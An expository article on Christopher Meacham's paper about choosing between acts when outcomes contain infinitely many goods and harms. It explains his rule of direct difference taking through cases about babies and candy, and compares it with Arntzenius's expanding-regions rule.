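# Christopher Meacham's "Too Much of a Good Thing": choosing between acts when outcomes contain infinitely many goods and harms

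## Why infinitely many goods and harms defeat expected utility

According to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, an agent should take the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Utilitarianism and related moral theories use the same rule, with the total good in the world as the value.

The rule can fail to rank a better act above a worse one if the world contains infinitely many people. Suppose each of them has a utility (a number for how well their life goes) of 1, and someone can give one of them a chocolate. The gift would raise that person's utility to 2 and change nothing for anyone else, so it plainly makes things better. Yet the total is infinite both without the gift (1 + 1 + 1 + ...) and with it (2 + 1 + 1 + ...). A utilitarian who compares totals therefore has to call both giving and not giving the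 chocolate permissible.

The case comes from Christopher Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* (*Synthese* 198(8), 2021, pp. 7309–7349), which appeared online in 2020 and which some later authors cite under that year. Meacham claims that an agent should compare acts by taking the difference in expected value for each good or harm and then adding up the differences. He calls this rule direct difference taking and claims that it does better than its main rival, Frank Arntzenius's proposal, which compares ever larger regions of space and time.

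### Expected utility, one contribution at a time

In ordinary cases, an act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences, or degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An outcome here is a complete way the world might turn out. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that an act will lead to an outcome worth 10, and 0.7 that it will lead to one worth 2. The act's expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so it ranks above an act that is certain to lead to an outcome worth 4.

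Textbook versions start from one number per outcome, and in the chocolate case that number is no help. Meacham therefore starts lower down, with utility contributions: single things that add to or subtract from the value of an outcome, such as a moment of pleasure, a satisfied desire or a whole life. Which of these count is a matter for the moral or prudential theory that one wants to extend. He then writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

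EU(a) = Σ_i cr(o_i : a) · Σ_j u(o_i, c_j)

The inner sum adds up the values u(o_i, c_j) of all the contributions c_j in an outcome o_i. The outer sum weights each total by cr(o_i : a), the agent's credence that the act would lead to that outcome, and adds the results. With finitely many contributions in each outcome, this is the textbook formula with each outcome's value written as the sum of the values of its contributions.

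Decision theorists have long disagreed about how to read cr(o : a). Evidential decision theorists read it as the credence in *o* conditional on *a*, which is the credence that both hold divided by the credence in *a*. Causal decision theorists read it as the credence in *o* "imaged" on *a*. Imaging moves the agent's credence in each possible world to the most similar world where the agent does *a*, then adds up the credence in the worlds where *o* holds. The two readings differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. People who go to the doctor are ill more often than people who stay at home, so the credence in being ill, conditional on a visit, is high. But the visit does not cause the illness, so imaging on it leaves the credence in illness unchanged. Meacham takes no side, and his rule works with either reading.

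When an outcome contains infinitely many goods and harms, the inner sum has infinitely many terms, which can cause two problems. Some sums, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., grow past every bound. Others have a value that depends on the order of their terms. The standard example is the alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + .... Added in that order, the running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58 and so on, and they approach ln 2, about 0.69. If the same terms, each used once, are rearranged so that five negative terms follow every positive one, the series becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 − 1/10 + 1/3 − ..., and the running totals approach about −0.11.

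This happens because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so the result depends on the proportion in which one adds them. With *p* positive terms for every *q* negative ones, the sum is ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). (Meacham's text gives −0.11 for four negative terms per positive one, but the correct sum is exactly 0.) Such a sum is order-dependent, and it has no value until somebody picks an order. By contrast, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... and 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are order-independent, because in any order the first comes to 1 and the second goes to infinity.

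The problem is worse in a world with infinitely many happy lives at +1 and infinitely many unhappy ones at −1, because the total depends on the order in which we add them. It goes to infinity if we count two happy lives for each unhappy one, and to minus infinity if we do the reverse.

### Four sources of infinity

The chocolate case is one of four kinds of problem that Meacham distinguishes. Another arises when an agent has infinitely many acts to choose from. If someone can name any natural number and receive that much utility, every choice is worse than some other choice, so no act maximizes utility. A third arises when an act has infinitely many possible results. In the Pasadena game, a bet on a run of coin tosses, the result with probability 1/2ⁿ has a payoff of size 2ⁿ/n, and the payoffs alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the alternating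 harmonic series, whose sum depends on the order of its terms, so the bet has no definite expected value even though every payoff is finite.

Single goods of infinite value also cause problems. Meacham imagines a world of three people: the agent at utility 10, Happy Hannah at infinity, and Sad Susie, whom a chocolate would lift from 1 to 2. Because Hannah's utility is infinite, total utility is infinite whether or not Susie gets the chocolate. In the original chocolate case, everyone's utility is finite, and the infinity comes only from the number of people.

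That difference affects which replies are available. Someone who faces a wager with heaven as the prize can deny that heaven is worth infinitely much to them. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, points out that someone who believes in adding up value can't make a similar reply without giving up the theory, because if infinitely many lives each have at least some fixed positive value, their total value is infinite.

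To study infinitely many contributions without interference from the other three problems, Meacham makes several assumptions. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and finitely many states. The limit on states rules out the Pasadena game and matters later for an objection by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. He also assumes that each contribution's value is a real number, which excludes cases like Hannah's. Finally, he assumes that each outcome has at most countably many contributions, meaning that they could be labeled 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they can be added as a series.

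The countability assumption is not very restrictive if contributions are physical events. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, observes that a brain feeling pleasure takes up some volume of space for some time, and that only countably many such events fit into a four-dimensional world.

The last and most important assumption is that in finite cases, where every outcome has only finitely many contributions, an act is permissible exactly when it maximizes expected utility. This commits Meacham to risk neutrality and to totals that are plain sums. The sums may include contributions that belong to a whole pattern, such as the badness of inequality, as long as these are added like any other term. His proposal is therefore an extension of theories like utilitarianism to infinite cases, and any objection to utilitarianism in finite cases applies to the extension too.

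### Why the infinite case is not idle

Meacham argues that people already face this problem. On many physical theories, there is a non-zero probability, per unit of time, that a sentient being will form in any reasonably sized region of space. On many cosmological theories, the universe lasts forever. If the chance of such a being forming in each period never drops below some fixed *p* > 0, and the periods are independent, then the chance of seeing none in *n* periods is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. The chance of seeing any other fixed, finite number of beings also shrinks to 0. So with endless time, infinitely many of them will exist with probability 1.

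The beings in this argument are usually called Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance out of the faint heat of a nearly empty universe. For the physics, Meacham refers readers to Carroll (2017), *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. Carroll estimates that they form at a rate of about e to the power −10⁶⁶, so small that it makes no difference whether time is measured in seconds or in ages of the universe. In an infinite future, any steady rate above zero would produce infinitely many of them. Carroll thinks the leading cosmological model arguably has both the endless time and the random fluctuations this requires, though he argues that the accelerating expansion of space does not by itself guarantee such observers.

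Recent physics still largely supports an endless future. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, writes that modern data strongly suggest the universe will expand indefinitely. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but notes recent claims to the contrary.

Carroll wants to reject theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, which he calls "cognitively unstable". If such a theory were true, someone with our memories and data would most likely be a random fluctuation, and the data would be no evidence for anything, including the theory. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) reaches a similar result with ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which can give these theories very low probability.

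Neither argument solves the problem for expected utility maximizers. The formula multiplies each outcome's total by a credence, and any positive credence times infinity is still infinity. An agent who gives an infinitely populated world even one chance in a trillion gets an infinite or undefined expected utility for every act. To avoid this, the agent's credence in such worlds would have to be exactly 0.

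There could be infinitely many goods and harms even without Boltzmann brains. Bostrom argues that if space is infinite and contains infinitely many planets, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many ordinary people, some happy and some not. The physics here is also unsettled. The inflationary picture of the early universe implies infinitely many places where value can occur, and Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe it as influential but disputed. Still, giving all such theories zero credence would take unusual confidence.

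The problem remains even if people's acts can affect only a finite part of the universe. Meacham grants that this more promising reply helps a little, but the chocolate case needs only one person whom the agent can affect. Bostrom calls the result "infinitarian paralysis". For a utilitarian who compares totals in an infinite world, ending world hunger and causing a famine are ethically equivalent. Comparing averages doesn't help either, because a finite change does not change the average over infinitely many people.

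### Two repairs and their limits

One response is to use infinite numbers for the totals. The simplest version gives every such outcome the value ∞ or −∞, which Meacham considers too coarse. The value is the same with or without the chocolate, and it stays the same even if infinitely many people are raised from 1 to 2. The hyperreals allow finer distinctions. They extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones that obey the usual arithmetic, so adding 1 to an infinite number makes it larger. Meacham objects that it may be impossible to assign hyperreals to outcomes without making arbitrary prescriptions. He adds that in many cases the difficulty is identifying the right number, not a lack of numbers, because the sum depends on the order in which its terms are added.

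Ord (2025) has since made the best case for the fine-grained option in *Evaluating the Infinite*. His method identifies an infinite sum with the sequence of its running totals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... has the running totals 1, 2, 3, ..., which he labels ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... comes to 2ω. Adding *c* to one term adds exactly *c* to the total, so the method avoids the charge of coarseness. If the people in the chocolate world were placed in a line, their total would be ω + 1, compared with ω without the chocolate, wherever the lucky person stood.

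The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, and Ord acknowledges it. The construction needs an "ultrafilter", a rule for which sets of positions in a sequence count as large, to decide when two sequences stand for the same number. Many such rules are possible, and some sums depend on which one is used. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... comes to (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions count as large and to −ω/2 if the even ones do. Ord prefers to assert only what holds on every ultrafilter, which removes the arbitrariness but leaves some comparisons open.

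The hyperreal method still depends on order, because rearranging infinitely many values can change their total. For value spread through space, the method needs a privileged starting point, which physical space does not seem to have. Ord writes that he "can't see how to apply the hyperreal method" to an infinite set of persons in no particular order, and Meacham's objection still stands in that case. Ord's proposal looks strong for an endless stream of benefits to successive generations, because time puts them in order.

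The other repair is to drop totals and rank outcomes directly. Economists and philosophers have worked on such rankings since Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving, and many of their proposals give the right answer in the chocolate case. But people usually have to choose between acts with uncertain results, and a ranking of outcomes carries too little information for that. Suppose that o1 is better than o2 and o2 is better than o3, and that an agent can have o2 for certain or a 50/50 chance of o1 or o3. Let o3 be the world in which everyone is at 1. If o2 adds 1 unit to one person's life and o1 adds 100, the gamble is worth 50 extra units on average against a sure 1, and the agent should take it. If o2 adds 99 instead, the agent should refuse the gamble, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same.

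Which act is better depends on the credences and the size of the gaps between outcomes, so Meacham compares acts directly and uses the credences from the start. Arntzenius published the first detailed proposal of this kind in 2014.

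## Direct difference taking, built up step by step

Meacham builds his rule from seven small cases, most of them about babies and candy. The first three show how to compare two infinite sums. The other four deal with difficulties the comparison creates: people who exist in only one outcome, unclear identities, and uncertainty. In all seven, a utility contribution is the happiness of one whole life.

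### Adding up differences

In Stealing Candy, infinitely many babies each have a utility of 2. An agent can leave them alone or steal candy from the first baby, lowering that baby's utility to 1. As in the chocolate case, comparing totals doesn't help, so Meacham takes the difference for each baby and then adds up the differences. Doing nothing is better by 1 for the first baby and the same for everyone else, so the differences sum to 1 + 0 + 0 + ... = 1. An act is impermissible if its differences from some other act sum to less than zero, and permissible otherwise.

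In Stealing All The Candy, the agent can lower every baby from 2 to 1. The differences sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is not a real number, so Meacham lets sums take the values ∞ and −∞ as well. A series goes to ∞ if its running totals eventually rise above any given number and stay there. Doing nothing is better by ∞, so stealing is impermissible.

Meacham finds ∞ too coarse as a value for whole outcomes, but a sum of ∞ is not a problem here, because only its sign matters. If a third act left every baby at 0, it would be worse than each of the other two by ∞, and the method would still rank all three correctly.

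The third case is Egalitarian Sweetmeats. If the agent does nothing, the babies' utilities are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The alternative brings everyone to 0, so the differences again form the alternating harmonic series. If the babies are taken in numerical order, the differences sum to about 0.69, which favors doing nothing. If five even-numbered babies follow each odd-numbered one, the sum is about −0.11, which favors equality.

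*Alternating Harmonic Series* (2008) gives a short proof of the formula behind these figures. If we add *p* positive terms, then *q* negative ones, and repeat, the total after *m* rounds is h(2mp) − ½h(mp) − ½h(mq), where h(n) stands for 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For large *n*, h(n) is close to ln n plus a constant of about 0.58. The constants cancel, which leaves ln 2 + ½ ln(p/q). Riddle, in *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series*, cites Riemann's more general theorem that a series that converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other can be rearranged to reach any sum.

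A baby's number or date of birth has no moral or prudential importance, so Meacham doesn't let either fix the order. He counts an act as impermissible only if the sum is negative in every order. Neither act in Sweetmeats meets that condition, so both are permissible. Meacham also considers adding the terms by size, but objects that there is no smallest term to start with. Starting with the largest would work in this case and give ln 2, but it wouldn't determine an order if infinitely many babies gained 1 and infinitely many others lost 1.

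A simpler way to apply the test is to add up the gains and losses separately. If at least one total is finite, the sum is gains minus losses, whatever the order. If both are infinite, one can make the sum ∞ by counting enough gains before each loss, or −∞ by doing the reverse. So once we know which contributions to compare with each other, the rule forbids an act only if its total gains are finite and smaller than its total losses.

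### Matching contributions across outcomes

In Siblings, an agent must create either a happy sister or an unhappy brother for a lonely child. The child has a utility of 2 either way, so if the agent compares only people who exist in both outcomes, the difference is 0 and both acts are permissible. Meacham fixes this by comparing each contribution that has no counterpart in the other outcome with 0 (in brackets below).

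| Who | If the agent creates the sister | If the agent creates the brother | Gain from choosing the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely child | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sister | 2 | (0) | 2 |
| Brother | (0) | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Sometimes it is unclear who should be matched with whom. In Fusion, an agent can leave two children as they are, at 1 and 3, or fuse them into one child at 2. If the fused child is matched with the child at 1, the differences are 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. If the fused child is matched with the child at 3, the differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 3 − 2 = 1. The differences sum to 2 either way, so fusion is impermissible.

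With finitely many contributions, any one-to-one pairing counts each contribution exactly once, so the differences add up to the difference in totals. The same holds for expected values, so direct difference taking agrees with expected utility theory in every finite case.

In infinite cases, the verdict can depend on the pairing. In Rich and Poor, odd-numbered babies have a utility of 2 and even-numbered babies have −1, and theft would lower these utilities to 1 and −2. If we match each baby with itself, the differences are 1, 1, 1, ..., and theft is impermissible. If we instead match each rich baby with its poor neighbor in the other outcome, and each poor baby with its rich neighbor, the differences are 4, −2, 4, −2, ..., and both stealing and not stealing are permissible.

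Philosophers disagree about what makes someone in one possible outcome the same person as someone in another. Some take it to be plain identity. Others, following David Lewis, say that a person has "counterparts" in other outcomes, who resemble them closely enough. A counterpart match can hold in only one direction. Suppose Ann exists in one outcome, and another outcome contains both a perfect and an imperfect copy of her. Ann is the imperfect copy's closest match, but her own closest match is the perfect copy. One-way matches like this can give contradictory results, depending on which outcome one starts from.

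So Meacham allows only *acceptable pairings*, which meet two conditions. The pairing must be one-to-one, symmetric (if *x* matches *y*, then *y* matches *x*) and transitive (if *x* matches *y* and *y* matches *z*, then *x* matches *z*) among the contributions in the decision problem. It must also fit the facts about identity or the ordinary counterpart relation at least as well as any other pairing with these properties. If several pairings tie for the best fit, as in Fusion, an act is impermissible only if it is impermissible under all of them. In Rich and Poor, the ordinary counterpart relation matches each baby with itself and already has the required properties, so theft is impermissible.

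### The full rule

The last case, Candy Gamble, adds uncertainty. Every baby has a utility of 2, and the agent can gamble with all of their candy. With a credence of 1/3 the gamble lifts every baby to 3, and with a credence of 2/3 it drops every baby to 1. Meacham first works out what each baby can expect. The gamble gives each of them 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3, which is 1/3 less than doing nothing. (Wilkinson objects to this way of taking expectations, one contribution at a time.)

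Together these changes make up direct difference taking. An act *a* is impermissible if and only if there is some alternative *b* such that, for every acceptable numbering *N*, the following sum is negative or −∞:

Σ_n [ Σ_i cr(o_i : a) · u_N(o_i, n) − Σ_j cr(o_j : b) · u_N(o_j, n) ]

A numbering *N* gives every contribution in every outcome a natural number. It is acceptable if, for some acceptable pairing, matched contributions share a number and unmatched ones don't. The term u_N(o, n) is the value of contribution number *n* in outcome *o*, or 0 if that outcome has no such contribution. As before, cr(o : a) is the agent's credence that *a* would lead to *o*. The two inner sums are the expected values of contribution *n* under *a* and under *b*, and the outer sum adds the differences in the order 1, 2, 3, .... Renumbering the contributions changes the order, so "every acceptable numbering"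 covers every order and every acceptable pairing.

In Candy Gamble, let *a* be the gamble and *b* doing nothing. Each baby contributes 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, so the running totals are −1/3, −2/3, −1 and so on, down to −∞. Every baby contributes the same amount, so the sum is −∞ however the babies are numbered, and the gamble is impermissible. If the acts are swapped, the sum is ∞, so doing nothing is permissible.

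### Which acts the rule permits

A rule that compares acts in pairs could produce a cycle, with *a* worse than *b*, *b* worse than *c* and *c* worse than *a*, and then no act would be permissible. Direct difference taking can't produce such a cycle. Suppose that *a* is worse than *b*, and *b* worse than *c*, on every acceptable numbering. On any one of these numberings, the difference between *a* and *c* for each contribution is the difference between *a* and *b* plus the difference between *b* and *c*. The total differences add in the same way, and since the two being added are both negative, whether finite or infinite, their sum is negative. So *a* is worse than *c* on every acceptable numbering, which means *c* can't be worse than *a*.

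"Worse than" is therefore transitive, and since no act is worse than itself, the relation has no cycles. So if an agent has finitely many acts, at least one of them isn't worse than any other and is permissible. The proof works only if all three acts share a single numbering, which is why Meacham numbers the whole decision problem at once. The proof doesn't guarantee consistency from one problem to another, because a new option may change which pairing fits best overall.

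Two acts can both be permissible without being equally good. If the first baby in Sweetmeats got one extra unit of utility when the agent does nothing, the gains and losses would still both be infinite, so doing nothing and equality would both remain permissible. But the improved version of doing nothing is better than the original by exactly 1. If the original were as good as equality, the improved version would have to be better than equality, and it isn't. The same is true for a bonus of a trillion units.

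This kind of gap is hard to avoid. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, study rankings of worlds with the same infinite population. They accept dominance and an impartiality condition, which says that the ranking stays the same if people swap places in the same way in both worlds. Suppose that in one world each member of an infinite group A has utility 1 and everyone else has 0, and that in another world the same is true of a separate infinite group B.

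Swapping the groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. But they can't be equally good either. If they were, dropping one member of A to 0 would make the first world worse than the second. But the rest of A is still infinite, so it can swap places with B, and by the same argument the second world would have to be worse than the first.

Goodman and Lederman assume dominance, impartiality, and that the ranking of two worlds stays the same when one blends both, person by person, with the same third world. They show that if each world has only finitely many utility levels, no ranking that meets these conditions compares more pairs of worlds than the order-independent sum of differences does.

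The result doesn't cover Sweetmeats, where there are infinitely many levels, and in such cases it is sometimes possible to rank acts that Meacham's rule leaves unranked. Suppose that infinitely many people gain 1 each while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Both totals are infinite, so Meacham's rule permits either act, but Goodman and Lederman describe a consistent ranking on which the change is an improvement. A defender of the rule therefore can't claim that the mathematics rules out a ranking in every case where the rule gives none.

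### People who exist in only one outcome

When unmatched people are compared with 0, the result depends on where the scale's zero lies. Suppose one outcome contains a single person at 3, and another contains that person at 1 and a second person at 1. The differences are 3 − 1 = 2 and 0 − 1 = −1, so the first outcome is better by 1. On a scale that reads 10 units higher, the first outcome has one person at 13 and the second has two at 11. The differences are then 2 and −11, so the first outcome is worse by 9. Raising the scale by *k* changes the sum to 1 − *k*. With infinitely many extra people, even a tiny shift can reverse the result, because adding them at 0.01 each is infinitely good and adding them at −0.01 each is infinitely bad.

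Meacham notes that many economists, along with Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne, think a ranking shouldn't depend on the zero point. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, also sees a tension between a privileged zero and Zero Independence, the principle that only the differences between two worlds matter. If the same people exist in both worlds, there is no conflict, because moving the zero point leaves every difference unchanged.

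The dependence is not a new problem for someone extending total utilitarianism, which gives the same verdicts in this two-person example. A theory that adds up lives needs a level at which an extra life makes no difference. A decision theorist has more to explain, because the zero on a standard utility scale is arbitrary.

A choice may also change who exists in every later generation, and then assigning 0 to people who don't exist in an outcome doesn't help much. In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) considers a society that can conserve or deplete a resource. One person lives in each period. Under conservation everyone has a utility of 2, and under depletion the first two people have 3 and all later ones have 1. If no one exists in both futures, each person's utility is compared with 0. The gains from conservation are then 2 + 2 + 2 + ... and the losses are 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + .... Both are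 infinite, so both policies are permissible.

Jonsson proposes to match people by time of birth. The differences are then −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, ..., which sum to ∞ in favor of conservation. He bases the proposal on Derek Parfit's view that it makes no moral difference whether a policy affects the same future people or replaces them with others. Meacham could not simply adopt this matching. If identity is what counts, the best fit does not match two different people with each other, even if they are born in the same year. Jonsson also says that his counterparts need not resemble each other. To get his verdict in general, one would have to replace Meacham's second condition with a moral one.

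The change would have a drawback. Jonsson discusses a freezer of embryos that can be thawed in any order on an island with room for one person at a time. Life there is good in every second period, whoever is born. A different order can make one person better off and nobody worse off, and Meacham's rule then makes that order obligatory. If people are matched by time of birth, there is no difference between the orders, and Jonsson accepts this result. His method also assumes a tidy timetable of births, and he leaves messier cases for later work.

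### The unit of value

The rule's verdicts also depend on what counts as one contribution. In Sweetmeats, suppose each contribution belongs to a pair of babies, the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on. The differences 1/2, 1/12, 1/30, ... are all positive and sum to ln 2 in any order, so doing nothing is obligatory. If each contribution instead belongs to a group made up of the next odd-numbered baby and the next five even-numbered ones, the differences sum to about −0.11 in any order, so equality is obligatory.

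Meacham replies that his rule extends an existing moral or prudential theory, and that this theory, rather than the rule, chooses the unit and so determines what the contributions are. The reply works well for ruling out pairs and groups of six as units, since no serious theory of the good treats them as the things that have value. It helps less when two units are plausible.

Intensity or Duration is such a case. Infinitely many babies each live for three minutes, and an experience of pleasure takes one minute. The agent can give every baby all its candy at once or ration it.

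| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rationed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If each minute of pleasure is a contribution, there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so both acts are permissible. But if each life is a contribution, giving out the candy all at once is 1 worse for every baby, so it is impermissible.

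Arntzenius mentions the Weak Person Condition, which would give the second verdict. Askell and Jonsson call it the Weak People Criterion. It adds up the contributions within each life, then compares lives much as Meacham compares contributions, counting 0 for anyone who doesn't exist and requiring the same sign in every order. Meacham grants that it arguably does better in this case but prefers his own rule overall. The Weak Person Condition needs an account of what makes someone the same person over time. It also has problems if one life contains infinitely many contributions, or if an outcome has no time in it.

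Meacham defends his verdict in two ways. First, he argues that the preference for rationing rests on the thought that there are more bad minutes than good ones, and that such comparisons are doubtful when both sets are infinite. But one can prefer rationing without comparing the sets, because every baby is better off with it. Second, he argues that hedonic utilitarianism, the theory in this example, assigns value to moments of pleasure, so switching from moments to lives "just changes the topic".

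That is fair to a hedonist who thinks moments are what matter. But in finite cases, adding up pleasure by the moment gives the same total as adding it up by the life, so two hedonists could agree about every finite case and still disagree about the babies. Meacham's requirement that the rule match expected utility in finite cases can't settle which of them is right.

They can also disagree when the stakes grow without limit. Jonsson adapts a thought experiment of James Cain's in which each person lives for two periods, a bad one followed by a better one. The first person has −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Every life is better than in a world where the same people have 0 throughout, so a rule that compares lives favors the world with growing stakes by ∞. If gains and losses are counted separately for each period of a life, both are infinite,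 and Meacham's rule permits an agent to choose the world of zeros.

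## Comparing contributions or comparing regions: Meacham and Arntzenius

Meacham's rule, direct difference taking, ignores where goods and harms are located. Arntzenius's rule uses their positions in space and time to decide how to add them up. It therefore ranks many acts that Meacham's rule leaves unranked, but its ranking can change when people move, even if nobody's life gets better or worse.

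### Expanding regions

Arntzenius set out his rule in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014). He starts with a finite region of space and time, such as a house over one day, and calculates each act's expected utility, counting only what happens inside the region. He then repeatedly enlarges the region by a fixed distance in space and a fixed length of time on every side, recalculating each time. One act is better than another if its expected utility eventually becomes higher and stays higher by at least some fixed positive amount. This must happen on every acceptable expansion, wherever the region starts and however fast it grows. An act is impermissible if some alternative is better.

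In symbols, let EU_{s,i}(a) be the expected utility of act *a* inside the region at step *i* of an expansion *s*. Then *a* is better than *b* if and only if, for every acceptable expansion *s*, there are a number x > 0 and a step *i* such that

EU_{s,j}(a) > EU_{s,j}(b) + x for all j > i

The number *x* rules out leads that shrink towards zero, so an act that is ahead by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on is not better. If there are several possible outcomes, each has its own sequence of regions. The regions for different outcomes must start with the same shape and size, grow at the same rate, and be counterparts of each other at every step.

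The two rules often agree. Suppose the babies in Stealing All The Candy are evenly spaced along a line, and the region expands to include one more baby at each step. After *i* steps, the babies inside have a total of 2*i* if the agent does nothing and *i* if the agent steals, so doing nothing is better by *i*. Doing nothing is also better under every other expansion, so stealing is impermissible.

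This rule descends from one that Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published in 1997 to rank outcomes rather than acts. On their principle, one world is better than another if, for any finite starting region, it contains more value in every sufficiently large uniform expansion of that region. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, calls views of this kind expansionism. Vallentyne and Kagan left open whether the "locations" of value, meaning the things that have value and that one matches across worlds, are persons, positions in space and time, or something else.

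### Favoring the Positive

Meacham's main example of a case where Arntzenius's rule seems to do better than his own is Favoring the Positive. Infinitely many babies, one for each integer, are evenly spaced along a line in numerical order. An agent can either give a lot of candy to the babies with positive numbers, so that they have a utility of 9 and the others have 0, or give every baby a little, so that each has 1. Suppose the region starts with baby 1 and expands by one baby on each side at every step.

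| Step | Babies in the region | Total if positives get 9 | Total if all get 1 | Lead of the unequal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | −1 to 3 | 27 | 5 | 22 |
| i | 2 − i to i | 9i | 2i − 1 | 7i + 1 |

An expansion that starts far to the left favors equality at first. If it starts at baby −100, the unequal act moves ahead only at step 130. But the unequal act always moves ahead eventually, so equality is impermissible.

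If the positive babies got 1.1 instead of 9, the lead after *i* steps would be −0.9i + 1. This is negative from the second step on, so equality would be obligatory. The verdict changes when the positive babies' utility passes 2, as one would expect if they make up half of the line.

Direct difference taking permits both acts in both versions, because the gains and losses are infinite whether each positive baby gains 8 from the unequal act or only 0.1.

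Meacham replies that our intuition about the case assumes that the two groups of babies are equally large. If there were ten negative babies for every positive one, equality would bring a gain of 10 for each loss of 8, and the intuition would reverse. (Meacham's text has ten positive babies for each negative one, but the reversal needs the opposite ratio.) When both groups are infinite, we can match each positive baby with one negative baby or with ten, and either way no baby is left over.

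He is right that the verdict depends on the layout. Suppose the same babies stood in a different order, with ten of the others after each positive baby. Everyone's utility under each act would stay the same, but equality would be ahead by 2 in each stretch of eleven babies, so Arntzenius's rule would require it.

Giving up such comparisons altogether also has a drawback, as Wilkinson's example Firing Line shows. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and an agent must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Persons 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on die only under the first plan, and persons 5, 15, 25 and so on die only under the second. Both groups are infinite, so Meacham's rule permits either plan. It would still permit either if the second plan let only every ninety-ninth person die.

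Wilkinson proposes measuring infinite groups by their density, which is how often their members appear along the line. By this measure, one plan kills half of the people and the other kills a fifth. That gives expansionists a precise sense in which the two groups of babies are equally large. But Wilkinson grants that density is an odd way to count persons, because a group could grow or shrink just because its members moved. This is one reason he treats positions, which can't move, as the locations of value.

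### Population Density

Meacham's most serious objection to Arntzenius uses a case called Population Density. Infinitely many people, who all exist at the same time, need somewhere to live. An agent can house each of them either in a cube 1 meter wide, where they will be miserable and have a utility of 1/1000, or in a cube 1 kilometer wide, where they will be comfortable and have a utility of 1000.

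Every person is a million times better off with more space. But a cubic kilometer holds a billion small cubes, with a total utility of 1,000,000, and only one large cube, with a utility of 1000. The crowded option therefore has a thousand times the utility in any large region, so it is obligatory under Arntzenius's rule. Direct difference taking instead compares each person's utility under the two options. Everyone gains almost 1000 from having more space, so the spacious option is obligatory.

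The same people exist in both outcomes, and none of them gains anything from the crowding. So it does not help here that total utilitarians already accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happier one.

Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, describes a similar case with an endless line of utopian planets. If someone pulls all the planets an inch closer together, every large region contains more utopias. On expansionism, this is good enough to justify adding any finite number of dystopias.

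### Regions that don't match

Arntzenius's rule requires matching regions of the same size across outcomes. This is impossible if the agent is unsure about the structure of spacetime, as physicists were in the early debate about special relativity. Newtonian spacetime has separate distances in space and in time, while the Lorentzian spacetime of relativity has only a single combined interval, so the sizes of their regions can't be compared. The natural fix is to match sizes only among outcomes with the same kind of spacetime, but Meacham shows that this fails if the agent's act is evidence about which kind is real.

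His example is a version of Stealing All The Candy in which the agent's credence that spacetime is Newtonian is 0.9 given doing nothing and 0.5 given theft. If each region takes in one baby per step in every outcome, doing nothing leads after *i* steps by

(0.9 × 2i + 0.1 × 2i) − (0.5 × i + 0.5 × i) = i

But the repaired rule also accepts an expansion that takes in ten babies per step in the Lorentzian outcomes and one in the Newtonian outcomes. The difference is then

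(0.9 × 2i + 0.1 × 20i) − (0.5 × i + 0.5 × 10i) = −1.7i

The two expansions disagree, so the rule permits the theft, even though every baby is certain to be worse off. Direct difference taking forbids it, because each baby's expected utility falls from 2 to 1.

The example is odd because stealing candy is not usually evidence about physics, but the evidence can be much weaker if the theft does less harm. Suppose theft lowers each baby's utility only from 2 to 1.99 and raises the agent's credence in Lorentzian spacetime only from 0.1 to 0.101. An expansion with twenty Lorentzian babies per step then still favors theft.

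If some outcomes have no distances or no spacetime, even this link is unnecessary. Nothing fixes which regions in these outcomes are the same size, so one can always choose a sequence that includes more babies under one act than under the other.

Meacham raises three further problems about regions:

- **Island universes.** If a world has two disconnected spacetimes, a region that starts in one never reaches the other, so an expansion through an empty island shows no difference between theft and doing nothing. Arntzenius could require the starting region to include a part of every island. This works for finitely many islands, but with infinitely many the region becomes infinite at the first step.
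- **Value that no finite region contains.** Someone's desire to be remembered forever may be satisfied, but nothing in any finite region guarantees that it is. One can count such values separately and add them to every region's total. If there are infinitely many of them, though, comparing them takes something like direct difference taking, and the result is an awkward mixture of two rules.
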